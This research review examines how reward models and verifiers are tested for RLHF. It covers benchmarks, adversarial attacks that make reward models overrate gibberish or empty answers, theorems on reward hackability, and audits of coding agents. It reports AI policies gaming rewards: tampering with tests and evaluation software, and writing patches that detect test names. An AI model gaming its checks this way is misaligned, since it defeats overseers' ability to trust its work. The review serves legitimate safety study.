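The usual check on a reward model is a benchmark of replies with known labels. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the model must give its highest score to the one good reply among four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model in Malik and colleagues' comparison scored 84.1%.

Malik and colleagues then examined how well the benchmark score predicts results in *best-of-N selection*, where a language model writes several replies and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Across 113 reward models picking from sets of 16 replies, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks.

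The benchmark was much less informative about training. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that low scores roughly identified the weakest ones. Above those low scores, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse results, especially when they and the policy came from different base models. They conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite for good RLHF training but "not sufficient".

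One likely reason is that best-of-N selection optimizes much less strongly than training does. Picking the best of 16 replies can make any particular reply at most 16 times as likely, whereas training can make a highly rewarded reply thousands of times as likely. The selected replies therefore remain ordinary, much like those in the benchmark.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which write out their reasons before choosing between replies. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but on other tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

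Lai and colleagues think the explanation is *spurious correctness*, meaning a right verdict with a bad reason. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but its reason is that the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained against this judge could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, as did 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

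This measure looks more useful than accuracy alone, but two judges are a small sample, and the reasons a model gives may not be what determined its verdict. Gemini 3 Pro was also used to write the reference explanations and to assess which reasons matched them. It had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of the models tested, as we would expect if its assessments favoured explanations similar to its own.

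### Changes that should not matter

A second kind of check, metamorphic testing, changes a reply in ways that should not affect the ranking. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such changes to the original RewardBench. Some are harmless noise, such as typos, paraphrases or spaces around punctuation. Others are meant to mislead the reward model, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of correct code and "# good" after every line of wrong code, which doesn't change what either program does.

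Ten leading reward models lost accuracy when the benchmark was altered, and some did worse than guessing after certain changes. One change exposed a flaw in the benchmark's mathematics problems, where every correct reply put the final answer in a box and every wrong reply put it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats could reduce a model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so high scores on the original benchmark partly reflected a preference for boxed answers.

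Later tests cover more kinds of change. *Reward Auditor* (2025) separates accidental variations in users' prompts from stylistic variations in replies, such as a longer, more structured version of the same answer. *HARVE* (2026) introduces 1,203 matched pairs of good and exploitative replies across 13 patterns of exploitation. It reports severe failures on particular patterns across eight reward models, which an average over all pairs could hide. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs in which people preferred one reply even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Because the labels come from people's choices, these pairs test whether a reward model matches human intent, as well as whether it is consistent.

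Bias tests can also mislead developers who use them to guide repairs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a case in which a correction raised the correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a more general problem, in which a reward model favors several correlated features and penalizing one can redirect training towards another. It names flattery and confident wording as the most likely substitutes for length. A developer who tests only for length could then see the length bias fall and miss that the policy has become more flattering.

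Wu and colleagues chose their changes without looking at any particular reward model, and they expect changes aimed at one model to do more damage.

### Attacks that search for failures

Bukharin and colleagues built such an attack, Adv-RM, by training a language model to write replies that a chosen reward model overrates. The attacker needs some way to recognise a bad reply without asking a person each time, so Adv-RM uses a second reward model. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, the attacker's reward is

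R₁ − λR₂,

provided that R₁ is above the average for ordinary replies to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a lower reward. Suppose λ is 10 and ordinary replies average 0 on both models. A reply with scores of 1 and −3 earns 31, while a good reply with scores of 2 and 2 earns −18. The attacker therefore learns to write replies that the target finds acceptable and the other model finds terrible.

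Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target model scored the attacker's reply above another reply that a judge preferred. According to human judges, 100% of attacks succeeded against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% against a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to replies that merely repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model overrated long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the larger one overrated replies without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between the models, so a list of one model's weaknesses is a poor test of another.

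The success rate also depends on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 counted 71% of attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successful, while Llama 405B counted only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have fooled the AI judges too.

Because Adv-RM relies on a second reward model, it misses any bad reply that both models overrate. TOMPA, the attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), needs only the target model's score. It turns the attacker's text into meaningless strings before the reward model scores them, and rewards the attacker for high scores. The attack succeeds when the gibberish outscores GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

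The main target was the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2. Two versions of the attack succeeded on 97.6% and 100% of 800 replies. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5 points, while the gibberish averaged 33.6 in one version and 43.8 in the other. Both versions also succeeded more than 90% of the time against a second reward model.

An ordinary fuzz test with random strings would have missed this, because random gibberish averaged −3.4 points and never beat GPT-5's answer. Testing only shorter strings would also have understated the problem. In one version of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens (pieces of text) of the gibberish scored about 7 points on average, but the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30.

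### Judges that training fooled

These attacks establish that exploitable replies exist, but not whether those replies will cause problems in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on whether attacks predict such problems, because it reports both attacks on several verifiers and the results of training policies with those verifiers.

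In Huang and colleagues' study of mathematics problems, rule-based checkers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of unfamiliar notation. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the rejected answers. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf model in this role averaged 57.3% on six sets of test problems, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone.

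They then fine-tuned the same small model to be a better verifier. On fixed test answers, it now recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But when this verifier supplied the reward for training a policy, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy did not rise and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long meaningless text. This did not happen with the verifier from before fine-tuning or with the rule-based checker.

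Huang and colleagues afterwards tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of deliberately bad answer. Three of these kinds show how well such probes match the training results:

| Verifier | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts gibberish | Accepts misleading opening phrases | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | No |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | Yes |
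| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | No |

The probes correctly identified xVerify as safe. It is a *discriminative* verifier, which gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment during training. But the probes couldn't distinguish the other two verifiers. The untrained one failed more than a fifth of the time in all three columns, yet the policy did not exploit it. The fine-tuned one was less vulnerable to gibberish than before fine-tuning, yet gibberish was one of the two main exploits the policy used.

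Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the untrained verifier and that a stronger policy might succeed, which is plausible but untested. On this evidence, a very low attack rate is reassuring, while a high one shows that the verifier can be exploited, though the policy may not learn to do so in a particular training run. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of runs with one 7-billion-parameter policy.

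Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether a better judge prevents reward hacking. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as "recommends seeing a doctor if the fever lasts three days". A language model judges which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical and scientific questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

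Every 25 training steps, three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three models rejected.

| Judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

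The stronger judge greatly reduced exploitation but did not end it. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak judge made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, implied something it had to state, or was on the right topic without making the required point.

A fixed test would have ranked the two judges correctly. On replies from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B 4.8%. But this difference gave little indication that only one judge's error rate would rise during training.

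Another failure appeared with the strong judge, and no attack on a judge could have found it. When the three frontier models compared medical replies using the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Training had made the replies more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. The judge mostly followed the rubrics, but they didn't capture what was intended. To find this failure before training, an attacker would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the rubrics.

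### Does hardening against one attack stop the next?

Developers can add successful attacks to the reward model's training data, a practice known as *adversarial training*. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs that marked an ordinary reply as chosen and an attack as rejected, then retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with the standard one.

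This is evidence that attacks can help with training, since the benefit appeared in ordinary policies that were not trained to attack the reward model. But in a simulated setting where a stronger reward model served as the true reward, the best policy improved only slightly, and the main gain was that performance began to decline later in training. Using more than about 1,000 attack examples made the results worse, probably because the attacks resembled one another. The procedure also took about three times as much computing time as standard RLHF. The failure of Adv-RM after two rounds shows only that the reward model had become resistant to Adv-RM.

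Tamber and colleagues tested hardened models against other attacks. They started with 100 prompts on which every reward model ranked the replies correctly, then edited the rejected replies until one outscored the chosen reply or the search reached 512 steps. Separately, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the chosen reply and counted any increase in its score as a successful attack. Their combined method trained a reward model against several attacks at once, but not against replacing words with plausible alternatives proposed by a language model.

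| Attack | Used in hardening? | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to characters and words | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps | No | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | Yes | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The hardened model still failed against the unfamiliar attack almost every time, although the attack took an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Training against inserted sentences alone gave some protection against edits, but training on paraphrases, which had helped against Wu and colleagues' rewordings, did little against any of these attacks.

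Tamber and colleagues stress that the success rates depend on the size of the search. A shorter search would have made every model look safer. The number of steps needed may be more informative to a developer than the success rate, because it measures how much optimisation it takes to make the score unreliable.

The benefit in training was modest. An AI judge preferred replies from policies trained with hardened reward models in about 46% of comparisons and replies from policies trained with standard ones in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The policies trained with hardened models also stayed closer to their starting point. Hardening therefore seems to help even when many attacks still work, perhaps because ordinary training doesn't search for them.

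### Would a policy write gibberish?

TOMPA's results are alarming only if training could lead a policy to write similar strings. RLHF usually guards against this with a *KL penalty*, which subtracts from the reward β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. If a policy always wrote the same string, the penalty would be −β ln p, where p is the starting model's probability of writing that string.

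TOMPA's best gibberish scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Suppose a string has 2,000 tokens and the starting model gives each of them a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p, where p is the probability of the whole string, is about 13,800. The penalty is β times that number. At β = 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' main training runs, it would be about 690 points, far more than the gibberish's advantage. But TOMPA's strings contain a lot of repetition, which language models learn to predict. If the typical probability per token were 1 in 3, −ln p would be about 2,200. At β = 0.005, the penalty would then be only 11 points, less than the gibberish's advantage. These illustrative numbers show that the protection depends on the penalty's weight and on what kind of gibberish the reward model scores highly.

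The policy must also produce the exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. Zhang and colleagues trained their attacker without a KL penalty, and even before training, about 1% of its replies outscored GPT-5's answers once converted to gibberish. A policy that writes ordinary English would not have this head start.

Ordinary training does not always expose a reward model's flaws. Bukharin and colleagues trained policies for three times the useful number of steps, and human judges counted only 18% to 24% of the resulting replies as successful attacks. In the simulated setting, such policies often wrote good replies with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM was far more successful, partly because it rewarded bad replies that received acceptable scores, whereas ordinary training rewards high scores, which policies often achieve by writing good replies. But in Huang and colleagues'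 experiment, a policy that began with ordinary text ended up writing meaningless text because the fine-tuned verifier rewarded it.

TOMPA is therefore strong evidence that a reward model with a top benchmark score can still overrate gibberish, but weak evidence about what happens when a policy is trained with a substantial KL penalty. Such a policy is more likely to learn readable exploits such as padding and flattery. A developer who intends to train without the penalty has much more reason to worry about gibberish.

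### Forecasting the next few hundred steps

Attacks explore what a policy could eventually write. A different advance check estimates where training will move the policy first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, consider a developer who has edited a reward model and wants to know how the policy will respond. The developer samples about 16 replies per prompt from the current policy and scores them with both the old and the new reward model. For any feature f of a reply, such as its length, the forecast is

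change in f ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr),

where Δr is the new score minus the old one, Cov is the covariance among replies to the same prompt, and κ reflects how far training moves the policy.

Suppose four replies have 0, 0, 10 and 10 headings, and the edit raises the scores of the last two by 1 point. The covariance between heading count and score change is 2.5, so the policy should use more headings. If the replies with headings are also longer, the covariance between length and score change is positive too, so replies should also get longer, even if nobody meant to reward length.

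Wang and colleagues fixed their forecasts before training. They made eight edited reward models with different preferences for headings, lists and other features, and trained from six starting policies. They excluded two of the reward models from the main analysis, under a rule set in advance, because those models made replies grow out of control. For the other six, the forecast got the direction right in all 20 cases where it was consistent across starting policies, and explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. A forecast based on how much the reward model rewards each feature separately explained only 50%. When they replaced the reward model with a better one, their method explained 66% of the change.

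Forecasts of exploitation were reliable for a much shorter time. Wang and colleagues measured exploitation as the gap between the original reward model's score and the average score of two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits that had looked best were mostly the worst. A short trial run would have misled the developer in the same way. The ranking did not reverse for the three replacements with better reward models.

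The experiments used one small policy, with 1.7 billion parameters. The two stronger reward models come from the same Skywork family that TOMPA successfully attacked, although this matters less while the policy writes readable text. Unlike attacks, the method can't detect an exploit that never appears in the sampled replies, because such an exploit can't affect the covariance. The forecast also goes out of date as the policy changes. After one edit that made formatting less valuable, Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation at step 400. With one KL penalty, the incentive had roughly doubled, and with a smaller penalty it had changed sign. They recommend recalculating the forecast at checkpoints during training.

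## The case that no fixed reward can be verified in advance

Forecasts of exploitation can go out of date within 200 training steps, and a reward model hardened against one attack may fail against the next. Some researchers think better checks can't solve this problem, because training will eventually exploit any fixed reward that differs from what the designer wants. Großmann (2026) argues more generally, in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, that AI safety can't be settled "once and for all by verifying a particular model property". For rewards, the case rests on a theorem about pairs of rewards, an economic model of effort, and one laboratory's experience training coding agents.

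### Almost every imperfect reward is hackable

The definition of a hackable proxy by Skalse and colleagues always refers to a particular set of policies. Let J₁(π) be a policy's average true reward and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A switch from π′ to π would then look like progress and be a loss.

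"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. A higher proxy total then means at least one more rewarded room is clean, so the owner is no worse off even if the kitchen is left dirty. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner.

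The safer proxy also fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose π′ always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while π cleans only the attic. The owner prefers π′, by 1.5 to 1, but π scores higher on the proxy, by 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random) only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. The result still holds when the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

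The proof depends on a policy's *visit counts*. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

which works like a shopping bill, with rewards as prices and visit counts as quantities. Because this sum is linear, the policies with the same true reward as π lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts, and so do the policies with the same proxy reward. If the two surfaces cross at π, they leave a wedge in which the proxy reward is higher and the true reward is lower. A policy that gives every action some probability can shift its visit counts slightly in any feasible direction, including into the wedge. The only escape is for the surfaces to coincide, and by linearity they then coincide everywhere. The two rewards must therefore rank all policies in the same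 order or in exactly opposite orders, and opposite orders are hackable.

The theorem does not rule out a reward that ranks policies exactly as the designer does. A correct proof checker is such a reward if the designer wants only a valid proof of a given statement. Finite sets of policies are another exception, since Skalse and colleagues prove that they always allow an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, if three policies answer "42" with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1 and otherwise answer "58", any non-constant reward ranks them in one order or its reverse. The finite result guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, so developers still can't assume that the one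 they chose is safe.

### A bad trade exists, but training may not make it

A checker for "17 + 25" that accepts only "42" rejects the correct reply "forty-two". It has no false positives, but it is still hackable. A policy that always writes "forty-two" has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A policy that writes "42" half the time and "58" otherwise gets 0.5 on both, so switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. But the policy that maximises this proxy always writes "42" and is always right. A pair of rewards can therefore be hackable even when fully optimising the proxy gives a perfect policy.

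Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings, and training led to hacking in five.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition of reward hacking, under which a policy is hacking only if it earns less true reward than a chosen base policy. In one example, where a few autonomous cars regulate traffic, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a policy trained to maximise average speed earns less true reward than typical human driving. The definition ignores cases where the proxy ranks two policies in the wrong order but both improve on the base policy, which a developer would probably tolerate.

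The theorem also doesn't account for the size of a reversal. Suppose all rewards are 0 or 1, the verifier never rejects a correct reply, and only 1% of training prompts have any wrong reply that it accepts. Every policy's proxy reward then exceeds its true reward by at most 0.01. If training raises the proxy reward, the true reward can fall by at most 0.01. The pair is still hackable, but few developers would care, and the bound covers policies that don't exist yet. Establishing the 1% is hard. The stronger attacker found wrong but passing patches for 57.8% of Rajan's coding tasks, so the bound there would be at least 0.578, which is almost useless.

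Developers can also limit how hard they optimise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under stated conditions, when a single setting controls the strength of a policy's optimisation, the true reward changes direction at most once as that strength increases. Stronger optimisation may raise the true reward throughout, lower it throughout, or raise it up to a threshold and lower it afterwards. Stopping early is then a sensible defence, but developers have to measure the true reward along the way to find the threshold, because checking the proxy alone cannot locate it.

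### Effort moves towards what the reward measures

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers neglect tasks that are hard to measure. An output has N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, and the designer gives each a weight wᵢ. The evaluation covers only K of them. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, with diminishing returns on every dimension, and allocates it as if the weights were

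- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension,
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

Here rᵢ is the weight the reward gives to dimension i, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward, rather than the designer's aims, drives the agent's behavior.

The main step of the proof takes the ratio of each of these weights to the designer's. The ratio is 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and larger for every measured one. At the agent's optimum, a little extra effort is worth the same on every dimension. If the agent put more effort than the designer would into a dimension with the lowest ratio, it would have to put more into all the others too, and the total would exceed the budget. The agent therefore puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

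The theorem applies whether the loss is small or large. Suppose that correctness and clarity each have a weight of 1, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the effort budget is 100. The best split is 50 each, for a total quality of 14.1. If the reward measures only correctness, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80 on correctness and 20 on clarity, and total quality falls by 5%. With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1%, and with λ = 0.9 it is 23%.

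Wang and Huang assume most of their conclusion in the axiom that K is less than N, which means that the reward omits something the designer values. They think no alignment researcher should dispute their basic axioms, including this one, and they are surely right if the axioms are meant to explain an idea in economics. They also accept that formal verification might cover every dimension.

Their way of counting dimensions is also questionable. They treat an evaluator that returns one overall score as measuring a single dimension, even if the score takes many qualities into account. By that count, the designer's own objective, the weighted sum of all N qualities, also measures one dimension. Yet an agent that maximised it would allocate its effort perfectly, because the allocation depends on whether the score responds to each quality in the right proportion.

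Wang and Huang go on to argue that tools make the problem worse. Each of T tools adds at least one dimension, and some fraction α of the pairs add another, such as whether one tool's output suits the next. This gives

N ≥ T + α · T(T − 1)/2.

If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than T², the covered share K/N tends to zero. The paper concludes that hacking therefore becomes more severe "without bound".

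The fall in coverage follows from the assumptions, but the growth in severity doesn't. The proof relies on distortion increasing as coverage falls, which the earlier result never established. If the evaluation covers nothing, every weight shrinks by the same factor, 1 − λ, and the agent's effort is ideal. The square-root example shows how much depends on the weights. Let every pair of tools interact, let the evaluation cover five dimensions per tool, and keep λ at 0.5:

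| Tools | Dimensions | Covered | Loss if each measured dimension keeps r = 1 | Loss if r rises so that the reward's total weight stays equal to N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

The same fall in coverage can make the loss negligible or enormous.

The model's most practical result is a check that can be run in advance. Wang and Huang suggest estimating rᵢ from the reward model's gradients and wᵢ by asking experts or users, then comparing the two for each dimension. This comparison could have shown before training that the medical rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study gave little weight to errors.

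### The argument from experience with coding agents

The Qwen team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, draws on training coding models at Alibaba and concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the policy improves. The team judges a verifier by three criteria:

- *Scalability*: it is cheap enough to score outputs in the numbers that training requires.
- *Faithfulness*: its score reflects what the user actually wants.
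- *Robustness*: its judgements hold up on unusual inputs and under pressure from a stronger policy.

In the team's view, most verifiers meet only two of three criteria, which are scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what was intended. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful but exploitable, and expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too expensive to scale.

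The main evidence comes from bug-fixing tasks that use a test suite as the reward. The team first hardened the environment by removing later changes from each project's history and cutting network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then reviewed a model's attempts at the training tasks and checked how often attempts with each suspicious behavior passed the tests.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
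|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving a published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

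The Qwen team infers that hardening had reduced the advantage of the first five behaviors, but that retrieving solutions still helped. The second inference is plausible, though retrieval correlates only weakly with success (0.054). The first is doubtful because the table doesn't control for task difficulty. If the model tampers mainly when it is stuck, a pass rate of 41.5% could be far above that of honest attempts at the same tasks. Algorithms that compare attempts at the same task would then still reinforce tampering.

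The team also added two defences. Before training, an AI judge filters out tasks whose instructions are unclear or whose tests don't match the instructions. This filtering improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same. During training, a monitor reads the record of each attempt and reduces the reward if the agent appears to have taken a shortcut. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looks for new kinds of shortcut and adds them to the monitor's list.

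*The Verification Horizon* compares training with and without the monitor. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed by a detected shortcut, the *hacked resolved rate*, was 28.57% without the monitor and 0.56% with it. The share that passed without a detected shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53% with the monitor. The paper's introduction credits the judge and the monitor together for these results, but this comparison doesn't measure the judge's contribution.

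The overall pass rate was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the worse policy. But the same monitor both reduced the reward for shortcuts and determined which attempts counted as shortcuts, so a policy that learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed would score just as well. An independent review of the solutions the monitor classed as clean would help show whether the policy cheated less or cheated in ways the monitor missed.

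Even if the improvement is entirely real, it doesn't establish that verifiers must keep changing. The experiment compares an updated monitor with no monitor, and a fixed monitor might have done nearly as well. Another of the team's experiments suggests that a better-designed fixed verifier may be enough. When judges scored web pages from code and screenshots, policies learned to write ever longer code. A fixed judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this for the length of the run and led to better test scores.

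### What Rice's theorem rules out

In a footnote, the Qwen team cites Rice's theorem (1953) as independent support. The theorem applies to what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behavior.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) gives a standard argument that no algorithm can decide whether a program is safe for every program. Given any program e, one can build a new program that runs e and then does something unsafe if e finishes. An algorithm that could decide whether the new program is unsafe could also decide whether e finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every program.

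A reward specification, however, is one particular program, and its developer can choose one that is easy to analyse. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) explains that the theorem rules out a prover that works automatically on all programs, so people sometimes have to help, for instance by supplying a fact that stays true throughout a loop, as in the proof about the coffee robot's reward machine. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that if a system always halts and its inputs have at most a fixed length, one could in principle check every input. L bits of input give 2^L cases, usually far too many to check, so they recommend building systems from parts with proven properties.

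Rice's theorem does apply when a verifier must judge whatever code a policy submits, so no verifier that always finishes can accept all the correct programs and only those. But a verifier can reject everything it fails to prove correct, as Dafny's does, and then its only errors relative to the contract are rejections of correct programs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* makes a similar point about searches with a fixed limit, which always finish and give reliable "yes" answers.

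The theorem is also a poor fit for the claim that verifiers become less reliable during training, because undecidability doesn't change as training proceeds or depend on what the policy can do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to a much larger target, the behavior of a general AI system on all inputs. Großmann, who cites many results of this kind, grants that they concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

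### Checking a reward that will change

Defenders of advance checks should concede that, for most open-ended tasks, passing a check provides little evidence about how a much stronger policy would behave. What the reward should capture can also change after the check. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work seems harmless until a pathogen emerges that relies on a similar interaction, a development no one could have foreseen by testing the original reward.

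But a verifier that changes needs more checking than one that stays fixed, because any revision can make it worse. The Qwen team wrote five versions of the instructions for an AI evaluator of large coding projects. Before using the evaluator to select training data, the team tested each version on projects with known test results. The first version picked the best of several candidates 57.9% of the time, and the fourth did so 67.4% of the time. The fifth, which added more detailed rules, dropped to 59.6%, so the team kept the fourth.

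A failed reward can also be repaired instead of discarded. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that first trains a policy on the designer's own reward. People then compare the policy's behavior with that of a reference policy, and the algorithm learns a correction to add to the reward. It keeps the correction close to zero where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it favors lowering the score of the worse behavior over raising the score of the better one. The cycle then repeats with the corrected reward.

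On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. The comparisons came from a simulated person who knew the true reward, so real people might do less well. Changing the reward for a few kinds of transition was often enough. A developer can rerun the original unit tests and property-based tests on every corrected version before training resumes.

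## How often tested rewards accept wrong work, and whether repairs hold

A corrected reward that passes its old tests again is only as reliable as those tests. Coding tasks are good for measuring that reliability because the reward is itself a test suite, and a developer can run a suspicious patch alongside the accepted fix. Recent audits report error rates from below 1% to nearly 100%, partly because some audits count tasks that an attacker can exploit and others count wrong patches.

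### Confirming that a passing patch is wrong

Rajan's audit began with the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and dropped one because its gold patch failed in the test setup. The attacker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, received the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, labeled as the fix to avoid. It could propose up to three patches per task. Rajan ran the 127 patches that the attacker gave a confidence of at least 7 out of 10, and 25 of them passed, on 14 tasks.

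A patch that passes may be correct, so Rajan compared each of the 25 with the gold patch. Five were the same fix apart from trivial details such as spacing. For the other 20, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote *probes*, short programs that call the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Eighteen of these 20 patches gave a different result from the gold patch on at least one input. They covered 11 of the 49 tasks, so Rajan reports 22.4% of tasks as hackable. Without the comparison, the count would have been 14 tasks, or 28.6%, the figure given in the June 2026 version of the paper.

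Some of these patches blatantly target the tests. One applies its fix only if it finds the names of two test functions among its callers. Another handles a whole type of input by returning the exact bytes that the test expects. But a patch that differs from the gold patch somewhere may still be a reasonable fix. Rajan read the patches and found a clear hack on only 8 tasks (16.3%). Only 4 tasks (8.2%) had a patch that differed from the gold patch on an input that the bug report mentions.

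The sample is also small, and it isn't random, since all 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve software projects. Even in a random sample of that size, 11 hackable tasks would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 36%.

### Stronger attackers and more attempts

Rajan repeated the audit with the same tests and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Three runs used the same prompt, and three left out the excerpt from the gold patch.

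| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the gold patch | Tasks where it differs on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

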